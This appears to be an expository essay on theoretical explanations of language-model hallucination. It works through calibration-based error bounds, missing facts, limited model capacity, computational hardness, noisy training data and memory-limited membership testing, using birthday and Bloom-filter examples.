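In the example, all the errors fall below the threshold. The source and the model each devote 20% of their output to the birthdays of the 200 unknown people, but the model spreads its 20% over 73,000 statements because it can't distinguish the 200 true ones from the false ones. The bound is slightly lower than the true error rate, mainly because the proof allows for 1,000 valid texts below the threshold and the example has only 200.

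The two subtracted terms account for models that never err. Horokh and Rizzo check this for several such models. For a perfect model, p̂ equals p, so the calibration gap is zero. Its classifier may still reject valid texts that the source produces extremely rarely, but these make up at most |V|/|E| of the source's output, so the second term offsets these errors. For a model that only ever writes "I don't know", the calibration gap offsets the classifier's errors. If that sentence makes up 5% of the source's texts, the classifier rejects the other 95%, and twice its misclassification rate is 0.95. The gap is also 0.95, because the model always writes the sentence and the source writes it only 5% of the time.

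The same happens to a model that outputs only the 800 birthdays it has learned. Its classifier still rejects the other 200, but all of the model's output is in T, compared with 80% of the source's. This gap of 0.2 cancels the first term. In general, a model that makes no errors must have a calibration gap of at least 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E|.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration gap small

A small gap doesn't require any knowledge. For example, a model that picks uniformly among all the texts has a gap of zero, because it gives no text a probability above the threshold. But other models could have a large gap, so Kalai and colleagues need a reason to think that pretraining produces a small one.

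Their argument considers a simple change to a trained model. Multiply the probability of every text in T by a number s, then divide all the probabilities by their new total, 1 + (s − 1)p̂(T). The cross-entropy loss becomes

L(s) = L(1) − p(T) ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)p̂(T))

If s is greater than 1, the second term is the reduction in loss on texts from T, because the model now assigns them higher probability. The third term is the increase in loss from rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. At s = 1, the slope of this function is p̂(T) − p(T), which is the calibration gap apart from its sign. If the gap is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s lowers the loss, so the model was not at a local minimum.

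Suppose that texts in T make up 80% of the source's output but only 60% of the model's. Multiplying their probabilities by 8/3 raises the model's share to 80% and lowers the average loss by about 0.09 per text. This is a small reduction if the texts are long documents, whose total loss may run into the hundreds. The argument therefore depends on training that continues until even reductions this small are no longer possible. A low loss is not enough, as the example of the model that mostly wrote "yay" shows.

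The training program must also be able to make the change. Kalai and colleagues assume that the model family is rich enough to approximate the rescaled model. This is not trivial for a network that generates one token at a time, since its first-token probabilities would have to reflect how likely the finished text is to be in T. Nakkiran and colleagues state a similar condition for calibration over the meanings of answers. The model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it generates the first token. They test this by training a small add-on to the model to predict the kind of answer from the question alone.

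Measuring the gap at one threshold is a much weaker test than Kalai and Vempala's, so the theorem applies to more models. The test is also easier to carry out, since one can draw texts from the source and from the model and count how many in each sample have a model probability above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this estimate trivial, which is true for birthdays. For free text, someone would first have to decide how many plausible errors there are, because the threshold depends on that number.

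### Prompts and abstention

People mostly use language models by asking them questions, so Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to prompts. A prompt c comes from a distribution μ, and the model gives the response r with probability p̂(r | c). Every prompt has its own set of valid responses V_c and its own set of errors E_c. Half of the test examples are now prompts with responses from the source. The other half are prompts from μ, each with a uniformly random wrong response. The classifier accepts a response if its probability is above 1/min|E_c|, where the minimum is over all prompts. The theorem becomes

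err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

with δ again measured at the threshold. The proof is the same, except that it weights each step by how often the prompt occurs.

The birthday example gives the same numbers with questions in place of statements. The threshold is 1/364, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365 when asked about an unknown person. It no longer matters whether some people are more popular than others, as long as questions about unknown people make up 20% of the total.

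"I don't know" can now count as a valid response to every question. Each birthday question then has two valid responses, and the middle term rises from 1/364 to 2/364, or about 0.0055.

The bound can become uninformative when prompts differ, because it depends on a minimum and a maximum over all prompts. If even one prompt is a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the middle term is at least 1 and the bound is zero or negative. Applying the theorem separately to each kind of question, each with its own calibration gap, avoids this problem. Kalai and colleagues also prove another bound for multiple-choice questions, which they use to study weak families of models.

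The extension assumes that the training data consist of ideal dialogues whose prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. That seems likely because unfamiliar questions are usually harder, but the theorem does not prove it.

### Recovering the singleton rate

The theorem does not give the size of the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues calculate it for arbitrary facts, which yields a new version of Kalai and Vempala's bound that includes prompts and abstention.

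In this version, each question c has a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen uniformly at random to be correct, independently of all other questions. When the question comes up, the source gives the correct answer with probability α_c and otherwise says "I don't know". The training data consist of N such exchanges. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. An "I don't know" response counts towards N but not as an answer.

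For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The proof has to show that the misclassification rate is at least about half the singleton rate. By Good-Turing estimation, the singleton rate is close to the probability that the next exchange answers a question whose answer is not in the training data. On such questions, the classifier does no better than random guessing. The model has no information about the correct answer, so the proof can fix the model first and draw the answer afterwards, as Kalai and Vempala's proof did.

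Suppose the classifier accepts 10 of the 365 dates for an unknown person. It rejects the true date with probability 355/365 and accepts, on average, 10/365 of the wrong dates. These two error rates add up to 1, and each has a weight of one half, so the expected misclassification rate for this person is 1/2. The result is the same for any number of accepted dates. Doubling the rate gives the total probability of the unanswered questions, which is roughly sr. The main theorem then turns this into a bound on the model's errors.

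For birthdays, the term 2/min|E_c| is 0.0055, compared with 0.82 for the sparsity term in Kalai and Vempala's bound. Independent answers allow a sharper inequality than Markov's, because random variations on different questions largely cancel out. The resulting bound requires the extra assumption of independence and has a larger sampling term. With a million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the sampling term is 0.118 and the minimum error rate is about 7.7%. With a billion examples, the sampling term is 0.005 and the minimum error rate is about 18.9%.

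The bound can't be raised much further. Kalai and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that, like Kalai and Vempala's memorising model, repeats what it has seen. On other questions, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks an answer uniformly at random. With 99% confidence, its error rate is at most

sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

which is 0.1999 for birthdays with a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%. This model is calibrated at every threshold, not just at 1/min|E_c|, so demanding a stricter version of the same test would not raise the minimum.

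The algorithm also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training data does not prevent hallucinations. Suppose 30% of the training responses to questions about obscure people give an answer and the other 70% are "I don't know." The model copies these proportions, so when asked for a birthday it has never seen, it makes up a date 30% of the time. People write "I don't know" when they lack the answer themselves, so copying how often they do this does not make the model abstain on the questions it can't answer.

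### The bound runs one way

A high misclassification rate implies a high error rate if the calibration gap is small, but a low misclassification rate does not imply a low error rate. For example, a model might make one particular false statement about a birthday half of the time and spread the other half of its output evenly over the 1,000 true statements, giving each a probability of 1/2,000.

All the true statements are far above the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier accepts them. It also accepts the one false statement that the model produces, but this is only one of the 364,000 false statements in the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/728,000. The calibration gap is zero because every text that the model or the source produces is in T. The bound is therefore below zero, even though the model is wrong half the time.

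The proof undercounts errors above the threshold because it uses only the fact that the model gives each one a probability greater than 1/|E|, and ignores how much greater. The test also treats all errors as equally common, although the model may strongly favour one of them.

The table compares four models of the same 1,000 birthdays.

| Model | True error rate | 2 × misclassification rate | Calibration gap | Bound |
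|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a random date for each of the 200 unknown people | 0.1995 | 0.2000 | 0 | 0.1973 |
| Picks any of the 365,000 statements at random | 0.9973 | 1.0000 | 0 | 0.9973 |
| Always gives each unknown person the same wrong date | 0.2000 | 0.2005 | 0.2 | below 0 |
| Makes one false statement half the time | 0.5000 | 0.000003 | 0 | below 0 |

The third model always gives the same wrong date for each unknown person. It errs slightly more often than the first model, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its error rate, because its calibration gap cancels the misclassification rate. The model that recited only the 800 known birthdays had the same gap and made no errors. So when the gap is large, the bound cannot distinguish a model that gives no dates for unknown people from one that consistently gives wrong dates. This matters in practice because software that always chooses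 a model's most probable answer can turn the first kind of model in the table into the third.

Pretraining would probably not produce the fourth model. Moving the probability of the false statement it generates most often to the true statements would lower the loss by ln 2, or about 0.69, per text, and a calibration test at a threshold of 0.4 would show a gap of one half. The example shows only that the theorem's conditions don't exclude such a model.

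Das and Srivastava come closer to a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for hallucination. Every hallucination is an innovation, a statement from outside the training data. Conversely, a model that innovates at all has some chance of hallucinating, except with a probability of at most K/|U|, the largest possible number of true statements divided by the number of unseen statements. They also prove that calibration together with any missing mass implies innovation, so innovation is a weaker condition than those two combined. But the converse still requires all unseen statements to be equally likely to be true. The classification theorem also covers spelling and counting because it does not need this assumption.

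### Whether the theorem is too general

Generality has also drawn criticism. *Paper close reading*, a 2026 commentary on the preprint's abstract and introduction, expresses wariness of papers that apply computational learning theory to modern AI, because the theory rarely refers to the structure of actual models and is so broad that some part of it applies to almost any problem. The commentator worried that the reduction would be "the trivial one", which turns a model into a classifier by thresholding its probabilities. The commentator also doubted that purely random facts are the reason for hallucinations and asked how the analysis handles limited model capacity, but acknowledged that the rest of the paper might answer these concerns.

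The proof of the reduction is short but can still be useful. However, the reduction does not by itself explain why a model generates errors, because the inequality relates the model's error rate to the same model's misclassification rate. Saying that a model generates errors because its own probabilities fail to separate valid texts from errors comes close to describing the same failure twice. An explanation needs an independent reason why the model could not have classified well. For arbitrary facts, the coin-flip argument provides one that applies to every possible learning algorithm. Other errors need a separate reason.

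In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala presented the theorem as a way to connect the causes of hallucination to the causes of misclassification, which researchers understand much better. He listed three causes of misclassification: too few examples, a poor model and computational difficulty. The Nature article calls the analysis an "organizing lens" and uses it to explain why a base model can spell well but still make up birthdays. Horokh and Rizzo express the difference in terms of VC dimension. The rules of grammar have a short description, so a model can learn them from a limited number of examples. For birthdays, the VC dimension is as large as the number of people, because any combination of claims about different people could be true.

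The proof is general and doesn't assume that language models write one word at a time. People often blame hallucinations on this way of writing, because a model can start a sentence that it can't finish truthfully. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, it matters no more than the fact that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A particular model design may still cause additional errors.

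The theorem can be defended as a way of sorting errors by cause, but it doesn't show which cause produced a given error. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, attribute a "no-free-lunch-style logic" to the classification accounts, in which a model can't infer a random fact it has never seen and so has to guess. They add that the calibration assumption forces the model to give probability to unseen facts. They instead study a closed world, in which a model only has to recognise the facts from its training data and may treat every other statement as false. No fact is missing in this setting, but they argue that a model with limited memory will still accept some false statements.

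The reduction is compatible with this account too, since a model that can't retain facts will also classify them badly. In the birthday example, the bound is 0.1973 if the training data left out 200 of the 1,000 people, or if it covered everyone but the model failed to retain 200 of the birthdays and guesses those at random. More data would help in the first case, and a larger memory or a database to look things up in would help in the second.

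## Missing facts, poor models and irreducible noise

*Paper close reading*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, raised the concern that Kalai and colleagues may conflate three of the reasons a classifier can fail: mistakes by the reward model (the trained grader used in post-training), limits on what the language model can represent, and unavoidable errors, described as "uncomputable, random noise". The commentator had read only the opening of their paper. The full paper distinguishes these causes, although it treats some much more thoroughly than others.

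The classifier in the theorem is the language model itself, however developers trained it, so the theorem does not involve the reward model. Training with a reward model that scores false answers highly can lead a language model to give them, but that is a separate cause of error.

### Missing facts

If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the model can only guess it. The resulting error is estimation error, which comes from having too little data. It is not random noise, because the person has only one birthday and a document that states it would supply the missing date.

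The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, but only once, before training. Every document that answers the question then gives the same answer. Lottery numbers are drawn anew each time, so someone who has read the results of ten thousand draws still can't predict the next one.

Suppose each document mentions one of 1,000 people, all equally likely. After about 1,600 documents, 20% of the people are still missing. After about 4,600, only 1% are, and a model that has memorized its training documents would make up a birthday for about 1% of the people instead of 20%. Real text mentions some people far more rarely than others, so adding documents still reduces the missing share, but much more slowly.

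Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking for a birthday that is not written down anywhere, a question that will remain unanswerable. The date is fixed, but no amount of text from the source reveals it. Their theorem sets no minimum error rate for such questions, because when the source never contains the answer, the response in it is always "I don't know", and a model that matches the source gives the same response.

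### Models that cannot represent the answer

More data does not help if no model in the family can represent the right answer. To measure this limit, Kalai and colleagues take a family of language models and turn each one into classifiers. Every choice of parameters θ and threshold t gives a classifier that accepts a response r to a prompt c if p̂_θ(r | c) is greater than t. If 𝒢 is the set of all these classifiers, the least error that the family can achieve is

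opt(𝒢) = the minimum, over all g in 𝒢, of Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D,

where D is the Is-It-Valid test and f(x) is the correct label. The classifier in the main theorem belongs to 𝒢, so its misclassification rate is at least opt(𝒢), and it follows that

err ≥ 2 × opt(𝒢) − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

This bound is useless for questions with few possible answers, because the middle term is then large. For multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain, they prove a bound without either subtracted term. If every question has at least C choices,

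err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(𝒢)

With two choices, the error rate is at least opt(𝒢). With many choices, it is at least nearly twice that.

The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the chance that a response is accepted equals the probability the model gives it. On a four-choice question, for example, a model might give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each wrong answer 0.1. The classifier then rejects the right answer 30% of the time and accepts a given wrong answer 10% of the time. Each kind of mistake has a weight of one half, so the average misclassification rate is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2. Multiplying by 2 × (1 − 1/4) gives 0.3, which is how often the model answers wrongly. At least one threshold must do as well as the average, so opt(𝒢) can't exceed 0.2.

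Calibration is unnecessary here because a random threshold counts every wrong answer in proportion to its probability. But opt(𝒢) may be much lower than the average error over random thresholds. A fixed threshold of 0.5 classifies all four answers correctly. If the same is true for every question, opt(𝒢) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The bound is only useful when no model in the family, at any threshold, can separate right answers from wrong ones.

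Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. Their example uses two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…".

The possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind", and only the one that matches the subject is correct. Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model must give each response the same probability after both. If it gives "her mind" probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second. Its average error rate is (1 − q + q)/2, which is one half for any q.

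The theorem gives the same number. The test contains four combinations of prompt and response, each with a probability of one quarter. A classifier built from a trigram model must label "her mind" the same way after both prompts, so it gets one of the two wrong. The same is true of "his mind", so opt(𝒢) is 1/2, and the theorem gives 2 × (1 − 1/2) × 1/2 = 1/2. More training sentences of this kind would not change this.

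A model that used the previous eight words would have the pronoun in its context. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word contexts and 10³² possible eight-word contexts, and most of the eight-word contexts will never appear in any training set. Lengthening the window therefore reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, unless the model can generalise across similar contexts, as neural networks do.

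Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation may also explain invented references, which the singleton rate does not explain. They do not calculate opt(𝒢) for this case. Its value also depends on how much the network can store.

### A poor fit, and the counting of letters

Kalai and colleagues also call a model poor if its family could represent the right answer but training has not found a good member. opt(𝒢) does not measure this kind of failure. The commentator describes an algebra mistake that many people would call a hallucination. A chatbot solving x² + 2x − 1 = 0 correctly reaches x + 1 = ±√2, then writes x = 1 ± √2 instead of −1 ± √2. No fact is missing, and a model that can do the earlier steps can presumably represent the last one. The main theorem covers the mistake, because any false text can count as an error, but it doesn't explain why the model makes it.

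Errors in counting letters are harder to classify. A language model receives "DEEPSEEK" as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, counts letters reliably by spelling the word and checking each letter. Kalai and colleagues conclude in the preprint that R1 is a better model for this task, assuming that R1 and V3 had similar training data.

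Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. A model that had learned which letters each token contains could add up the number of Ds in each one (one, zero, zero and zero). Kalai and colleagues do not prove that a family of current models is unable to do this, and later results suggest that it can. In the checks reported by *Paper close reading*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both answered correctly without reasoning. DeepSeek's default chat model still answered 3 without reasoning, but answered correctly with it. The checks used a single question that had been public since September 2025, so the models might have learned its answer. Still, a poor fit explains the results better than a limit of the whole model family does.

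### Noise in the question and noise in the data

The theorem excludes noise by assuming that the source never produces an error (p(E) = 0) and that every text has one fixed label, valid or not. A classifier that assigned every text its correct label would make no mistakes, so the irreducible part of the misclassification rate is zero. The errors counted in the theorem therefore include none of the commentator's "random noise".

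The correct answer to a question sometimes depends on context that is missing from the prompt. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones and means land lines, while the model answers about cellphones. Their framework leaves out such hidden context. Suppose 70% of the people who send this prompt mean cellphones and 30% mean land lines. A model that must answer about one kind will be wrong at least 30% of the time, even with unlimited data. A model that can ask which kind the user means can avoid this error.

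False training data are another kind of noise. If a share η of the source's statements is false and the model matches the source perfectly, then p̂ = p and

err = p̂(E) = p(E) = η

No fact is missing in this case and the model represents the source exactly, but it still writes falsehoods.

Both kinds of error can occur together. Return to the model that knows the birthdays of 800 people out of 1,000 and picks random dates for the rest. Suppose now that 3% of the source's statements about each person give a wrong date, with all wrong dates equally common, and that the model has learned these frequencies for the 800 people. Its error rate is

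0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 364/365 = 0.2235

compared with 0.1995 when the data were clean. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' expectation that noisy data lead to more errors.

The theorem's lower bound on the error rate falls even though the error rate itself rises. The theorem still applies if we treat only the true statements as the source, but the 800 known birthdays make up 77.6% of the model's output and 80% of this cleaned source. This calibration gap of 0.024 lowers the bound from 0.1973 to 0.1733. The misclassification rate stays at 0.1 because every false date the model copied is too improbable to pass the threshold. Copied falsehoods can thus raise a model's error rate without making it a worse classifier, so the reduction to classification does not account for them.

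### When a model can do better than its data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies a model trained on answers from several experts, each equally likely to answer any given question. The paper proves that a model that matches this mixture can't do better on average than the best expert, because its score is the average of theirs. If three experts err 1%, 3% and 8% of the time, the model errs 4% of the time.

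But before sampling a response, software can adjust the probabilities that a language model learned. Lowering a setting called the *temperature* makes probable responses even more probable, and at the lowest temperatures the software nearly always picks the most probable one. Suppose an expert chooses at random among ten answers 60% of the time and otherwise gives the correct one. The correct answer has a probability of 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, and each of the nine wrong answers has 0.06. A model that matches the expert is wrong 54% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable answer is never wrong. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperatures remove errors of this kind and compare the effect to a majority vote.

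Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on chess games between human players. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third didn't surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the data. The experiment shows that errors in training data do not always limit how well a model performs, though it tested chess moves rather than statements.

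According to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), this method works as long as the experts' errors are uncorrelated. If 60% of documents repeat the same misconception, a majority vote always selects it, which raises the error rate from 60% to 100%. The method doesn't help with missing facts either, because when a model assigns equal probability to all 365 dates, no date has a majority.

All this assumes that training reproduces the frequencies in the data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this assumption by training small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. It compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. If a model copied the frequencies, the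 two would be equal.

When the errors were random, the largest of his four main models, with 86 million parameters, assigned the correct solution a probability of 59.0%. The smaller models assigned it less than half, partly because they gave some probability to solutions that had never appeared in the data. With four random errors for each correct solution, a model that copied the proportions in the data would assign the correct one 20%. The largest model assigned it 36.1%, so it filtered out some of the random errors, but far from all of them.

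Krestnikov also generated errors by applying one false rule consistently to all problems of a type. No model then preferred the correct solutions, except when the rule altered only the first multiplication in a problem. In that case, the correct share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. When he compared only solutions of equal length, the model of that size had a correct share of 49.3% for a consistent false rule. In later experiments with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the share was again about 50% for a consistent false rule, and it was 54% to 57% for random errors.

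These models are small and the texts artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial models. The results still suggest that η is a fair estimate of how often a base model repeats a consistent falsehood, but an overestimate for scattered mistakes. Conspiracy theories and common misconceptions are consistent falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues say in the preprint that post-training reduces them. They offer no theorem about false training data because they consider its effect self-evident.

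### Answers that are too hard to compute

A model may also fail because finding the answer takes too much computation. This is different from the commentator's "uncomputable" errors, which concern problems that no program can solve in general, however long it runs.

Kalai and colleagues use decryption as their example in the preprint. Two people share a secret key and use it to encrypt messages. The prompt is "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the encryption of a message drawn uniformly from a set M, and the source always gives the correct message. The Is-It-Valid problem here is to tell a correct pair of message and encryption from an incorrect one. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program without the key can do this much better than by flipping a coin.

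They say that a classifier β-breaks the encryption if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2. A coin flip corresponds to β = 0 and a perfect classifier to β = 1. If the classifier made from a language model doesn't β-break the encryption, the main theorem implies that

err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

For messages of 128 bits, the third term is negligible. With β = 0.01, a calibrated model gives a wrong decryption at least 99% of the time. A model that outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its calibration gap is 1, because the source always outputs an answer.

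Enough pairs of messages and encryptions would normally determine the key, and each encrypted message has one correct decryption, so neither a lack of data nor noise explains a model's failure to decrypt messages. The model family may even include a model with the key stored in its parameters, but no efficient training program could find it. Computational difficulty can therefore make a trained model worse than the best model in its family, a gap that learning theorists often attribute to limited data alone.

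The example assumes that secure encryption exists. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) lists other problems on which language models with limited running time must fail. One is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. For models that run in polynomial time, this result assumes P ≠ NP, the widely held but unproven belief that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Another problem is deciding whether statements in Presburger arithmetic, a formal language for adding whole numbers, are true. This result needs no such assumption, because mathematicians have proved that deciding these statements takes doubly exponential time.

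*Hallucination Stations* (2025) uses the time-hierarchy theorem, which proves that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less. The paper concludes that a language model will unavoidably hallucinate if the prompt contains a task that takes more time than the model spends on the prompt. This conclusion is too strong, because a model can get more computing time by writing out intermediate steps or running a program, as the letter-counting models did, and a model that recognises a task as too long can decline it.

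The exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about hardness, has turned out to be false. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) describes it as the claim that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, for deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Its running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than n. Any argument that language models must err because 3-SAT takes exponential time therefore rests on a false premise.

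The refutation doesn't affect the decryption example or the other two works, because none of them assumes the hypothesis. It also has no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms still tries every possibility on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Unfamiliar prompts

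Users often ask questions that differ from those in the training data, which is known as *distribution shift*. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model that has mostly seen comparisons between light and heavy things may answer "lead". Kalai and colleagues think distribution shift may also contribute to errors in counting letters, but they consider a poor model more likely to be the cause because reasoning models succeed at the task.

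Distribution shift can raise or lower the error rate. In the birthday example, if the share of questions about people missing from the data rises from 20% to 50%, the error rate rises from 0.1995 to 0.4986. If users ask only about famous people, the error rate falls to zero.

The theorem holds for any distribution of prompts, including the one users produce. But pretraining gives reason to expect a small calibration gap only on prompts like those in the training data. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap may be so large that the bound no longer constrains the error rate.

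### Causes and remedies

More data, a better model and more computation each help with only some of these causes. Abstaining helps with most of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, but a model that has learned a consistent falsehood may not be uncertain about it.

| Source of error | Covered by the theorem? | What would reduce it |
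|---|---|---|
| Facts missing from the training data | Yes | More data; abstention |
| Family of models that can't represent the answer | Yes, through opt(𝒢) | A better model; abstention |
| Suitable family but poorly fitted model | Yes, but opt(𝒢) doesn't measure it | Better training; reasoning step by step; abstention |
| Answer too hard to compute | Yes, if classifying answers is also hard | More computation, where enough is available; abstention |
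| Unfamiliar prompts | Yes, but the calibration gap may be large | Data that include such prompts; a better model; abstention |
| Prompt that doesn't determine the answer | No | A clarifying question; abstention |
| Scattered mistakes in the training data | No | Cleaner data; low-temperature sampling |
| Consistent falsehoods in the training data | No | Corrected data; post-training |

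## False statements from limited memory

A model can also misstate a fact that appears many times in its training data. Guo and Li attribute such errors to limited memory. They study a closed world in which the training data contains every fact, so the model only has to remember a list, but it has too few bits to store the whole list. They prove that, under a standard measure of error, the most memory-efficient strategy is to accept some false statements as confidently as true ones.

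### Membership testing and Bloom filters

Computer scientists call this task *membership testing*. A program receives a set of n items, keeps some record of them, and later has to determine whether a given item belonged to the set. Here the set contains the facts, and the items being tested are plausible statements.

The program could store the list exactly. If there are a million false candidates for each fact, this takes about 21.4 bits per fact, because the record has to distinguish the right set of facts from every other set of the same size. In 1970 Burton Bloom described a record that takes less space but is sometimes wrong. A *Bloom filter* is a row of bits that all start at 0. The program runs each fact through several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn any text into a seemingly random position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a statement,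 it computes the statement's positions and accepts the statement if all those bits are 1.

Every fact passes this test, so all of the filter's errors are false positives. A false statement passes only if the facts happen to have set all of its bits to 1. With 10 bits per fact and seven hash functions, about half of the bits are 1, and a false statement passes with a probability of about 0.8%.

Better methods can improve on this, but there is a limit. Suppose a program accepts all n facts it was given and a fraction ε of all statements, including those facts. The accepted statements can contain only about εⁿ of the possible sets of n facts. To handle every possible set, the program needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ different memory states, which takes log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. With 10 bits per fact, ε can't be lower than 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

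### The price of telling facts from non-facts

A Bloom filter answers yes or no, whereas a language model can give a statement any score between 0 and 1. To cover both, Guo and Li compare the distribution of scores on facts with the distribution of scores on non-facts. They measure the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two distributions P and Q,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all values x

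For each value drawn from P, we work out how many times more probable it is under P than under Q, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws. It is zero if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P can produce a value that Q never produces.

Let μ_K be the distribution of a model's scores on facts and μ_N the distribution of its scores on non-facts. Choose limits on the average error for each. As the number of facts grows and they become a vanishing share of all plausible statements, Guo and Li prove that

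bits needed per fact = the smallest KL(μ_K‖μ_N) that satisfies both limits

The bits on the left are the model's *memory budget*, the information its parameters hold about which statements are facts. For a filter that always scores facts 1 and scores non-facts 1 with probability ε, the divergence is log₂(1/ε), as in the counting argument.

A model's scores can't contain more information about the facts than its memory does. When facts are rare, the information in the scores about which statements are facts adds up to n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits, so the model needs at least that much memory. The proof that this much is enough can use a numbered list of formulas, each of which gives every statement a random score from μ_N. The chance that one formula gives all n facts scores that look like μ_K is about 2^(−n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N)). A program that tries about 2^(n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N)) formulas will probably find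 one that does, and storing its number takes n × KL(μ_K‖μ_N) bits. Guo and Li build a filter on this principle, though they note that it is too slow for practical use.

In this limit, a model that accepts any facts at all needs infinite memory to avoid false positives entirely. With finitely many candidates, the memory needed is finite, such as the 21.4 bits above. Some facts need little memory. Once a model has identified the person in a question, 8.5 bits are enough to pick out one of 365 birthdays. The theorem therefore matters most for facts with a huge number of plausible alternatives, such as titles of papers.

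### Why forgetting is a worse use of memory

The theorem gives the amount of memory required for each level of error, but a model with too little memory could err in different ways. It might fail to store some facts, or give everything a middling score. Guo and Li work out how such a model should err to minimize log loss, the kind of penalty used in pretraining. The loss is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a non-fact with score x.

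For any limits on the two average losses that are strict enough to require memory, exactly one pair of score distributions needs the least memory. Every fact gets the same high score x*. Most non-facts get 0, but a fraction q of them also get x*. The memory required is log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so

q = 2^(−bits per fact)

With 10 bits of memory per fact, the model gives 1 in 1,024 false statements the same score as a fact. If there are a million possible false statements for every fact, it accepts about 977 false statements for every true one. Each additional bit per fact halves that number.

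Forgetting some facts leads to a higher loss than accepting a few non-facts, as an example with two models shows. Both have 10 bits of memory per fact. The first recognises 90% of the facts and gives them a score of 0.9. It gives everything it doesn't recognise a score of 0.001, because the log loss would be infinite if it gave a forgotten fact a score of 0. Its average loss is 0.79 on facts and 0.0017 on non-facts. The second model recognises every fact, along with 1 in 1,024 non-facts, and gives everything it recognises a score of 0.83. Its average loss on non-facts is the same, but its average loss on facts is only 0.19.

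In the optimal model, a score threshold applied afterwards cannot remove the false statements and keep the facts, because any threshold that excludes the accepted non-facts also excludes every fact.

A developer who cares about yes-or-no answers rather than log loss could train a different model that gives up some facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, prove a bound for this case. If a model has R bits per fact and accepts a share α of the facts, it must accept at least a share

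2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

of the non-facts, where h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α). With 10 bits per fact and a million false candidates for each, the minimum is as follows.

| Share of facts accepted | Share of non-facts accepted | False statements accepted per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,174 | 315 |
| 70% | 1 in 47,800 | 21 |

Forgetting some facts can prevent most false positives. Guo and Li's conclusion that a model should recall everything and hallucinate depends on using log loss.

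The model's confidence in its hallucinations also depends on the proportion of facts in training. Memory determines how many non-facts share the facts' score, but not how high that score is. If half of the training statements are facts, the loss is lowest when the facts and the 1 in 1,024 non-facts that share their score all get 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. If non-facts outnumbered facts by a million to one in training, the best score for the same statements would be about 0.1%.

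### Experiments with strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the theory on small transformers, the type of neural network used in current language models. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, out of about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings. The three models had 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, so the middle one had one parameter per fact. Each training step used all of the facts and an equal number of new random strings, and trained the model to give the facts high scores and the new strings low scores.

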